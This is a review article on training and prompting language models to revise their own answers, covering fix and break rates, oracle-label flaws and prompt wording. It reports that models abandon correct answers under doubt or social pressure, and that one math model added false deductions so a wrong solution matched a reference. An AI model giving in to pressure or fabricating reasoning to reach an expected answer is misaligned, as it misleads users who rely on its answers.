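# Training language models to correct their own answers from signals of uncertainty

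## What self-correction means and how it is measured

In research on large language models, self-correction means a model's revision of an answer it has already produced. A person or program asks the model a question, then asks it to review its answer and give a final one. This requires no second system or human reviewer, so it is easy to add to a product. However, the model may fail to detect a mistake on the second look, or may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to revise better. Some also give the model an uncertainty signal, which is any indication of how likely its first answer is to be wrong.

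### Answers, second attempts and training

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. It can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). In sampling, a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are picked. Sampling can produce a right answer to a question on one run and a wrong answer on the next. On mathematical questions, models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

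For a second attempt, the model runs again on a longer input that contains the question, its first answer and an instruction to reconsider. The network does not change between the two runs. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common procedure with three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. Other procedures skip the written feedback.

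Training changes the network's parameters. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model an input and a target text, and adjust the parameters to make the target more probable. To teach revision, the input can contain a question and a first answer, and the target is the answer the model should give after reconsidering. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and a scoring rule assigns each a reward, such as 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. Training then makes high-reward attempts more probable. Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning does not need good target texts, only a way to score what the model wrote.

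### Where the information for a revision comes from

Intrinsic self-correction uses no information from outside the model. Other procedures bring in test results from a code interpreter, documents from a search engine, comments from a person or feedback from a stronger model. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that revision works when such external feedback is reliable. That result shows that a model can act on a good error report, and leaves open whether it could have found the error alone. The distinction concerns what the model receives at the moment of revision, so a model whose training drew on answer keys can still self-correct intrinsically afterwards. (Kamoi and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for prompting without fine-tuning.)

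An oracle label marks an answer as right or wrong according to an answer key. Some experiments use these labels to request a revision only when the first answer is wrong, so revision can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Kamoi and colleagues class such experiments as unrealistic because a system in ordinary use has no answer key.

They also object to tests that start from a weak first answer. In parts of Self-Refine, a 2023 method, the prompt for the first answer contained unsuitable instructions or wrongly labelled examples, while the prompt for the revision was sound, so some of the measured improvement could have come from the better prompt. A fair test of intrinsic self-correction starts from the best first answer the model can give with the same information it has when revising.

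### The four outcomes of a revision

The first answer is right or wrong, and so is the revised one, which gives four outcomes: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked them across 29 open-weight models, that is, models whose parameters anyone can download. One of them was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, its counts were these:

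| | Revised answer right | Revised answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| First answer wrong | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |

Accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0% because revision fixed more answers than it broke. The fix rate is the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right, here 381 of 1,089, or 35.0%. The break rate is the share of right first answers that revision makes wrong, here 44 of 230, or 19.1%.

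Only the two changes of verdict affect the total. Wrong first answers make up a share (1 − accuracy before) of all questions, and revision turns a fraction of them, the fix rate, into right ones. Right first answers make up a share equal to the accuracy before, and revision loses a fraction of them, the break rate. Therefore:

accuracy after = accuracy before + (1 − accuracy before) × fix rate − accuracy before × break rate

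This follows from counting, so it holds exactly for any set of questions where both the first and revised answers are graded. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and revision has a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 10%. The model corrects 6 of the 30 wrong answers but changes 7 of the 70 right ones to wrong, so accuracy falls to 69% even though the fix rate is twice the break rate.

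Published tables do not all use the same denominators. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives each outcome as a percentage of all questions. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, 11.0% of answers went from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Because only 11% of the first answers were right, these similar percentages correspond to a break rate of about 77% and a fix rate of about 12%. Accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but a second answer drawn without regard to the first would produce similar rates, so the gain is poor evidence that the model recognised its errors.

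### Confidence and critique

An equivalent pair of measures comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, which also tests a fine-tuning method. Their confidence level is the probability that the revised answer is right given that the first was right, which equals 1 − break rate. Their critique score is the probability that the revised answer is right given that the first was wrong, which is the fix rate. Accuracy after revision is then a weighted sum:

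accuracy after = accuracy before × confidence level + (1 − accuracy before) × critique score

Replacing the confidence level with 1 − break rate gives the earlier formula. In the worked example, this is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The name "confidence level" can mislead, because the score measures how often right answers stay right after revision, not a probability stated by the model. For tasks with free-form answers, Yang and colleagues estimated both scores by sampling ten times per question for open models and three times for closed ones. For multiple-choice questions, they read the probabilities of the answer letters directly from the open models.

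Neither score is enough by itself. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports methods with high self-correction rates that still ended with lower accuracy than more selective ones. The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B that its answer was probably correct, its average confidence level over three benchmarks rose from 90.9% to 96.2%, but its critique score fell from 29.3% to 14.6%. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered the confidence level to 67.8% and raised the critique score to 48.7%. A fix rate or break rate therefore applies to a particular model, prompt and set of questions, and has to be measured again in another setting.

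Accuracy before and after revision does not reveal the two rates. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) illustrates this with Huang and colleagues' well-known finding that GPT-4, revising without outside feedback, fell from 191 to 183 right answers on 200 GSM8K problems. We can tell from these totals only that GPT-4 broke eight more answers than it fixed. Nine first answers were wrong, so it could have fixed anywhere from 0 to 9 of them and broken 8 to 17 right ones.

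### The break-even condition

Revision raises accuracy when the gain in the formula exceeds the loss, that is, when (1 − accuracy) × fix rate is greater than accuracy × break rate. Rearranged:

fix rate / break rate > accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

where accuracy means accuracy before revision. The right-hand side is about 2.3 at 70% accuracy, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. It climbs because a strong model has few wrong answers left to repair and many right ones to lose. At 95% accuracy, as Reitich points out, a break rate above 1/19, or roughly 5.3%, guarantees a loss even if revision repairs every single error.

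Two GSM8K results from Yang and colleagues show how first-answer accuracy affects whether revision helps. Llama3-8B had a fix rate of 44.9% and a break rate of 8.3%, a ratio of 5.4. With a first-answer accuracy of 71.0%, it needed a ratio above about 2.4 to improve, and its accuracy rose to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo had a fix rate of 23.9% and a break rate of 3.2%, a higher ratio of about 7.5. But it started at 93.6%, where improving required a ratio above 14.6, and its accuracy fell to 92.1%. The drop in accuracy therefore does not prove that the stronger model is worse at revising its answers.

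For strong models, the break rate matters most. At 95% accuracy, lowering the break rate by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to final accuracy, while raising the fix rate by one point adds 0.05. Liu and Meng's experiments in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* fit this arithmetic. Of the seven models they tested, those that held or gained accuracy, such as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had break rates below about 0.5%, and those that lost accuracy, including GPT-5, had higher ones. A highly accurate model can still improve. In the tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 97% to 100% on Boolean satisfiability puzzles, where a proposed solution is easy to check, and broke no right answers. A model that never changes its answers also has a break rate of zero, but its fix rate is zero too.

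The formula extends to repeated revision. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that both rates stay constant from round to round and derives that accuracy approaches fix rate / (fix rate + break rate) from any starting accuracy. With rates of 20% and 10%, the limit is 66.7%, so the model in the worked example would fall from 70% to 69%, then 68.3%, and continue towards that limit. If oracle labels hold the break rate at zero, the limit becomes 100% for any fix rate above zero, which explains why experiments with oracle labels can look so impressive. The predicted accuracy closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds of revision on a range of models and benchmarks. Constant rates are still an approximation, since the questions that remain wrong after several rounds are likely to be the hard ones.

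### When a repaired format looks like a repaired answer

All these quantities depend on a grading program that finds the final answer in the model's text. If the program finds none, perhaps because the model hit its length limit, it marks the answer wrong. A revision can therefore count as a fix when it only restates a correct answer in a form the program can find. If the first answer was marked correct and the revision hits the length limit before giving an answer, that counts as a break.

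Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy after revision into a part from questions where both answers were readable and a part from questions where readability changed. They examined 29 combinations of model and task. In the 12 where a substantial share of answers was unreadable, the part from changed readability was larger. Revision appeared to lower accuracy when prompts tended to cut the text short, but appeared to raise it on the same models and tasks once the prompts were repaired. The part from readable answers stayed small throughout. Forcing a readable answer out of the reasoning the models had already written closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the readable-answer effect. The main experiments used models of 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the check on two much larger models covered only five combinations, so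 the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain. Studies could expose the problem by reporting the number of unreadable answers before and after revision.

### Majority voting at equal cost

A revision may not be worthwhile even when it truly improves on the first answer, because the same computation could produce several independent answers to the original question. One revision means generating at least two answers, and a written critique adds a third piece of text. Kamoi and colleagues therefore require studies claiming that self-correction beats other methods to include a strong baseline that uses a comparable amount of computation, and note that many studies omit it.

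The usual baseline is self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced. The model samples several chains of thought for one question, and the most frequent final answer is selected. This works because correct chains tend to reach the same answer by different routes, whereas mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. Voting can still select the correct answer when the model produces it only 30% of the time, provided each wrong answer is less common. If a wrong answer is the most common, extra samples make the vote more likely to select it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, an older Google model, improved on GSM8K from 56.5% with one chain to 74.4% with a vote over 40.

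Recent comparisons disagree on whether revision can beat voting over independent answers. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, voting over independent answers beat successive revision when both methods generated the same number of answers. Voting over the revised answers did not close the gap. Gu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of exploration. When the models could see an earlier solution, they wrote much shorter reasoning and often repeated themselves.

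Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found the reverse at an equal token budget. Successive refinement did better in 43 of 45 settings, and for Qwen3-235B on the same competition it reached 76.7% against 30.0% for the vote, with six chains each. Part of this advantage may come from the cap of 4,096 tokens per chain, because an independent attempt at a hard problem may not finish within that limit, while a refinement can continue from the work already done. Matching the number of answers instead favors the vote, because revisions that contain less reasoning use less computation than fresh attempts. A convincing comparison would match total tokens and give every independent attempt enough tokens to finish.

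## Asking a model to revise its answer without outside feedback

The simplest way to get a model to revise its answer is to ask it to. In early 2023, several research groups reported that this made language models considerably more accurate. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) repeated some of those experiments without telling the models which answers were wrong, and accuracy fell. Researchers have since found that the wording of the request and the type of task account for much of the difference between these results. Most results from 2023 and 2024 come from models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the numbers are out of date. Some of the methodological flaws discovered in that period still occur in recent work.

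### The methods of 2023

Three methods attracted most of the attention. In Self-Refine, the model writes feedback on its own output, uses it to rewrite the output, and repeats. RCI, short for "Recursively Criticizes and Improves", prompts the model to find problems with its answer and then improve it. In Reflexion, a model tries a task, writes down what went wrong and tries again with those notes. Their shared assumption was that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Kim and colleagues, who developed RCI, reported gains of about 7% on GSM8K and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

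Given these gains, Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer at first. One possible reason is that a model writes token by token and cannot go back to change an early step, but on a second pass it can inspect the whole answer. Experiments can test whether models make good use of that second pass.

### The test without oracle labels

Huang and colleagues used three prompts. The first asked for an answer with reasoning. The second, on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The third told the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found. A second round repeated the last two prompts, so one round took three model calls and two rounds took five.

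GPT-3.5 answered the whole GSM8K test set and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, and GPT-4 answered a random sample of 200 from each. Both models also answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, without access to the articles. In one condition, a program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The percentages of right answers were these:

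| Model and dataset | First answer | Revised with oracle labels | Revised without labels, one round | Revised without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
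| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

With oracle labels, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but most of that gain required no ability to find a mistake. Each question has five options, so four remain once the label rules out the first choice. Guessing randomly among those four would find the right answer a quarter of the time on the first try and another quarter on the second. This alone would raise accuracy to 87.9%.

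Without labels, GPT-3.5 lost about half its accuracy on the same CommonSenseQA questions. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options often seem somewhat relevant, so a prompt that asks the model to find problems with its answer can push it towards one of them. On GSM8K, where the model had to work out a number, GPT-3.5 kept 74.7% of its first answers through both rounds. When it did change an answer, it replaced a right one with a wrong one more often than it corrected a wrong one.

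Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. GPT-4's 2.5-point loss on CommonSenseQA is five questions out of 200. But scores consistently fell. Huang and colleagues also tried three different review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, over two rounds and two datasets, and all 24 scores were lower than those of the first answers. The size of the losses varied greatly. GPT-4 Turbo's GSM8K accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question, when it was prompted to verify its answer and explain. Under the default prompt, Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round and 36.5% after two.

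Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also offered an intuitive explanation that if the first prompt is good, the first answer is already the best the model can give to it, and asking for a review only adds distracting text. A drop in accuracy does not show whether the model failed to detect errors or to repair them, and later studies have measured the two separately.

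### Where the earlier gains came from

The gains of RCI and Reflexion on these datasets came from using the correct answers (oracle labels). RCI used them to decide when to stop revising. On HotpotQA, Reflexion compared each of the model's answers with the correct one and told the model whether they matched.

Huang and colleagues examined a second flaw, unequal computation, in a method called multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and then answer again. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds. A single response was right 76.7% of the time, and debate raised this to 83.0%. But the debate used nine responses per question, and a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Even a vote over three responses reached 82.5%. Huang and colleagues therefore regard debate as a way of finding the most consistent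 answer rather than a form of correction.

One task in Self-Refine was to write a text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt did not make clear that every concept had to appear. The feedback step then identified the missing concepts, and the share of concepts covered rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to include all the concepts, the first attempt covered 81.8%. Revising it with the Self-Refine prompts lowered coverage to 75.1% and took seven model calls instead of one.

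These experiments tested reasoning and constrained writing. Huang and colleagues left open whether revision could help with things like style or safety, where a model may more easily judge whether a text meets the requirement.

### How the wording of the request changes the result

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, objected that a prompt asking a model to "find problems" encourages it to change its answer. They kept the first prompt that Huang and colleagues had used, set the temperature to zero and compared three versions of the later prompts. One was the original. Another asked the model to check whether its answer was correct or incorrect and act accordingly. The third avoided such words: it asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate one, and then to answer the original question again.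 Average accuracy over six datasets (five for Llama 3.1) was as follows:

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84 | 69.07 | 73.50 | 75.93 |
| GPT-4 | 89.09 | 80.52 | 86.66 | 89.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 55.75 | 56.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 71.78 | 74.76 |

For three of the four models, the original wording caused a large loss and the neutral wording a small gain. Liu and colleagues explain the loss by treating the extra changes as random. Suppose a question has k options, first answers have accuracy a, and the wording makes the model replace a share g of its answers with another option picked at random. Then:

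change in accuracy = g × [(1 − a) / (k − 1) − a]

If a model changes a random share of its answers to different options chosen at random, its accuracy is expected to fall whenever it starts above 1/k, the level of blind guessing among k options. With five options and an accuracy of 75%, changing 10% of the answers this way lowers accuracy by about 6.9 points. A model can therefore lose accuracy by changing some answers just because the prompt suggests that it should, even if it isn't bad at spotting errors.

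The gains from neutral wording were small, at about half a point to one point on average, and each revision took two extra model calls. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's rise from 75.92% to 76.00% is a difference of one question. Some gains may also have little to do with correction. When the first prompt did not ask for reasoning, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35%. Revision raised this to 75.92% if the model wrote its reasons before its verdict, but lowered it to 74.77% if the verdict came first. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt also gave 75.92%, without any revision.

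Whether a model gives its verdict before or after its reasons may also explain why temperature affects some models more than others. GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict first, and its revisions got worse as the temperature rose, while GPT-4 tended to reason first, and temperature made little difference. According to Liu and colleagues, a model that has already written out its reasons almost copies its verdict from them, so random sampling rarely changes the verdict.

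Liu and colleagues found larger gains in the Qwen 2.5 family, but these are hard to interpret. The average over three benchmarks rose from 73.67% to 85.35% for the 14-billion-parameter model, but only from 80.61% to 81.16% for the 3-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, the larger model's first answers scored 74.53% and the smaller model's scored 85.22%, although the larger model would normally do better. Something other than lack of ability may have lowered its first score, such as answers in a format the grading program could not read.

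### "Are you sure?"

A follow-up question can act as a hint that an answer is wrong, even if it mentions no problem. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models 3,270 yes/no questions and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." All seven became less accurate. GPT-4o changed the smallest share of its right answers to wrong ones, 11.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B changed the largest, 58.8%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed 13.2%.

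We can also work out the fix rates from the published accuracies. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 69.6% to 49.2%, which implies that it changed about 67% of its wrong answers and 59% of its right ones. Whether it changed an answer thus had little to do with whether the answer was right, and its accuracy on yes/no questions fell to about chance. GPT-4o did better, with a fix rate of about 29%, more than twice its break rate. But 84.1% of its first answers were right. At that level, revision raises accuracy only if the fix rate is more than 5.3 times the break rate, so GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 79.2%.

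Repeating the question did not make the models settle on an answer. Over ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times. Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the Llama models with a tuned lens, a tool that translates each layer's state into the token the network would predict at that point. The predicted answer changed between successive layers 14.1% of the time during revision, compared with 8.3% during the first answer. Replacing "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong." produced almost the same pattern across the layers, so the neutral question had much the same internal effect on these models as a flat denial. The comparison could not include the models behind ChatGPT because they do not expose their internal states.

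For those models, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each part of the conversation influenced the final answer by deleting that part and recording the change in the answer's probability. The request to reconsider usually had the most influence when a right answer turned wrong, whereas the original question tended to have the most when the right answer survived. They therefore tried repeating the original question at the end of the request. The break rate fell from 11.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o and from 34.0% to 23.1% for GPT-3.5. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 58.8% to 52.8%, so the position of the question explains a small part of that model's behaviour.

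A second remedy was supervised fine-tuning on as few as four examples in which the model kept a right answer after the challenge. This reduced the break rate of Llama-3.1-8B to zero, but mostly by stopping the model from changing its answers. Its final accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than that of its first answers, which means it repaired about 2% of its errors.

Models made more kinds of mistakes when revising their work on longer tasks. In a text-based simulation of household chores, GPT-4o completed 35.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 14.2% after revision. One model first put two pillows on a sofa by fetching them one at a time. On its second attempt, it tried to pick up both at once to save time, which the simulation did not allow. Models also often failed because they kept planning without acting. o1-mini averaged 15.4 planning steps in failed attempts and 5.3 in successful ones.

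A plausible reason that a neutral question works like a denial is that people usually ask "Are you sure?" when they have some cause for doubt, so in ordinary text the question often comes before a correction. In these experiments it follows every answer, right or wrong, so it carries no information about whether the answer is correct. A model that treats it as evidence of an error will give up right answers.

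Some newer models still lose accuracy when asked to reconsider their answers, but not all do. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 fell from 133 right answers to 67 after being asked "Are you sure?", while another model in the same test rose from 169 to 174, correcting seven wrong answers and changing two right ones to wrong.

Stronger forms of pressure also make models abandon right answers more often than they lead models to correct wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Llama model with simple doubt, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and social pressure. The models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers, respectively, but reached the right answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of the cases where they had started wrong. The two rates are not quite comparable, because a question usually has many wrong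 answers and only one right one, but that asymmetry is part of why changing an answer without new information is unlikely to improve it.

The content of the challenge also matters. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of telling a model that its answer is wrong from the effect of offering an alternative answer. On short factual questions, the alternative answer accounted for almost all of the effect on the model's response. Challenges without an alternative still made some right answers wrong, but neither these challenges nor simply repeating the question corrected wrong answers. Subject matter also has an effect. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models that faced plausible arguments for a wrong answer gave in more often on moral disputes, security studies and law than on mathematics.

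The share of answers a model changes when challenged is a poor measure of its quality. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven leading models, comparing each conversation with a copy without the challenge. One model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any work. The models' ranking when challenges only expressed doubt was almost unrelated to their ranking when challenges asserted the opposite answer.

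### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct their best first answers on general tasks. They identified feedback as the bottleneck, because models could rarely produce a reliable account of their own errors. The survey does not rule out that better prompts could work, and Kamoi and colleagues noted that most studies had used very simple prompts to ask for feedback.

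Besides reliable outside feedback, they identified two conditions under which revision works. The first is fine-tuning on a large set of examples, often more than 100,000 for methods that teach a model to write feedback. It was unclear whether small training sets would be enough. The second is a task in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it. This is the only condition under which models can revise successfully without fine-tuning or outside feedback.

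For some tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing it. A model asked to name politicians born in New York can take each name in its list and ask itself where that person was born, which is easier than recalling a correct list in one go. In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and a single calculation shows whether a proposed solution works. Many practical tasks have no such easy check. For example, confirming the answer to an obscure factual question takes about as much knowledge as giving it.

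Small models may fail to correct an answer even when reliably told whether it is right. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports tests in which small models failed to improve even with oracle information. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to correct its answers without outside feedback.

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues directly examined how the task affects revision, using newer models from Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. The tasks included Boolean satisfiability puzzles, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. A solution can be hard to find, but the model can check one by going through the clauses. The researchers also used word games, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Revision improved results in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and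 benchmark, and 19 of those improvements were statistically significant.

The gains were largest on the satisfiability puzzles, where revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. Revision turned at most 2.1% of a model's puzzle answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on the other question sets. The 2.1% was for Mistral Large, and the 13.25% was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Their break rates, the shares of initially right answers that became wrong, were about 6% and 38%.

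To see whether ease of checking explained the pattern, Stav and colleagues had two language models score the 23 types of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard on how easily someone could verify an answer without looking anything up, and on how much reasoning the task required. They compared these scores with the average gain from revision using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Recommending films scored low on both measures and ranked last, with revision lowering performance by 4.3 points. The correlation with ease of checking was statistically significant for three of the five models taken individually.

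Part of this result is uncertain because the prompts differed. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt asked only for a short answer or an option letter, while the revision prompt let the model think step by step. Some of the gain may come from reasoning that the model could have done the first time, as in the CommonSenseQA experiment by Liu and colleagues. This would also explain why tasks requiring more reasoning gained more, but it does not obviously explain the stronger link with ease of checking. On the satisfiability puzzles, only the revision prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one.

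The comparison is fairer on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. All five models improved on these questions too, by 1.2 to 7.0 points, but only two of the gains were statistically significant. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote or any other method that uses as much compute, so their results show only that two passes can do better than one.

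In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should point a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of cases, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models kept their clues more often and scored higher after revision.

### Repeated revision and falling uncertainty

Other research studies revision to reduce toxic language and social stereotypes, where the aim is easy to state in general terms. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave a 7-billion-parameter model the same kind of instruction, such as to avoid bias and stereotypes. The model's answers improved and then settled. It reached its best performance in the first round on multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, and in about six rounds on average when the task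 was to make a text less toxic.

The model's uncertainty also fell. For multiple-choice questions, Liu and colleagues measured it from the probabilities of the options. For free text, they sampled several responses and measured how much their meanings differed. Both measures declined over about ten rounds, so the model gave more consistent answers. Calibration also improved, meaning the model's confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

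Revision may not have caused the improvement on the stereotype questions. The first round added the instruction to the original question, before the model had given any answer. Performance peaked in that round, so the gain came from a better first prompt. Kamoi and colleagues had raised the same objection to earlier work on harmful language, in which the first prompt did not ask the model to avoid harmful content.

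To study the mechanism, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic content from the network's internal states. Instructions to be moral moved these states away from toxicity, and changes in the states predicted with 83% accuracy whether uncertainty would rise or fall between two rounds. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents more direct evidence. In its experiments, artificially adding the instruction's recorded effect on the internal states changed the model's behaviour even more than the instruction had.

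These experiments do not show that a model is probably right once its answers have settled and its uncertainty is low. When Liu and colleagues gave the model immoral instructions in every round, its internal states also settled, but on the toxic side. The model moved in the direction of the instruction, whether good or bad. The conversation also included its earlier answers, which may have made it more likely to repeat them regardless of their quality.

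The improvement in calibration depends on whether the model starts out under-confident or over-confident. *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, described the model as under-confident before it received the instructions. Greater confidence brings such a model's estimates closer to its true accuracy, but it would make an over-confident model's calibration worse unless its accuracy also rose. Both versions left out reasoning tasks because of the dispute over whether revision helps there. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a mathematical problem ten times out of ten shows no uncertainty on this measure, so only a comparison with known answers can show whether low uncertainty goes with correctness.

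## Finding an error and repairing it as separate abilities

Revising an answer involves three abilities that researchers can test separately: detecting whether the answer is wrong, locating the first wrong step in the reasoning, and producing a right answer from there. An uncertainty signal can help the model detect an error, and a signal for each step could help locate it, but the model still has to repair the answer itself.

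### Locating the first mistake

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2. The five tasks were sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and completing sequences of brackets. For the first four tasks, at least three non-experts looked for the first wrong step in each solution. For the brackets, a program did most of this checking. The human reviewers agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that a careful reader could easily see the mistakes.

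Five language models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with an overall accuracy of 52.9%. PaLM 2 reached at most 24.7% on solutions it had written itself.

The prompting method affected which errors the models made when checking solutions. When GPT-3.5 gave one verdict on a whole word-sorting solution, it recognised all 34 mistake-free solutions but located none of the 266 mistakes. A model that always reports "no mistake" would get the same score. When GPT-3.5 instead reasoned about each step before judging it, it located 15% of the mistakes but recognised only 20.6% of the mistake-free solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each additional check gives the model another chance to report a mistake. A model can therefore detect more mistakes just by reporting them more often.

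The models were also poor at the easier task of judging whether the final answer was right. Tyen and colleagues scored them with a weighted F1, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Calling every answer wrong would have scored 78, because 85% of the answers were wrong. GPT-4, judging one step at a time, scored between 75.7 and 85.7 depending on the task.

Errors can be hard for models to locate even when they are given a correct solution. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models incorrect solutions to math problems, with or without a correct reference solution. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o located the first error 54.5% of the time without the reference and 63.6% with it. On harder problems with longer solutions, its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 43.7% with the reference. Rewriting the reference to follow the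 incorrect solution's method helped most models further, so part of the difficulty was matching two different methods.

Models' ability to solve problems was only weakly related to their ability to locate errors in someone else's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Math scored highly on the problems but did poorly at locating errors. When it had to correct a solution, it often left the first error in place and added false deductions later so that the final answer matched the reference. In one such case, it got the same step right when it solved the problem on its own. Training a model to solve problems therefore does not guarantee that it learns to locate errors.

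### Repair when the location is known

To test repair separately, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake. Their software deleted the wrong step and everything after it, then sampled up to eight replacements for that step and used one that differed from the original. The model continued from there to a new final answer. For comparison, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. These were the resulting fix and break rates, in percent:

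| Task | Fix rate, true location | Fix rate, random location | Break rate, true location | Break rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

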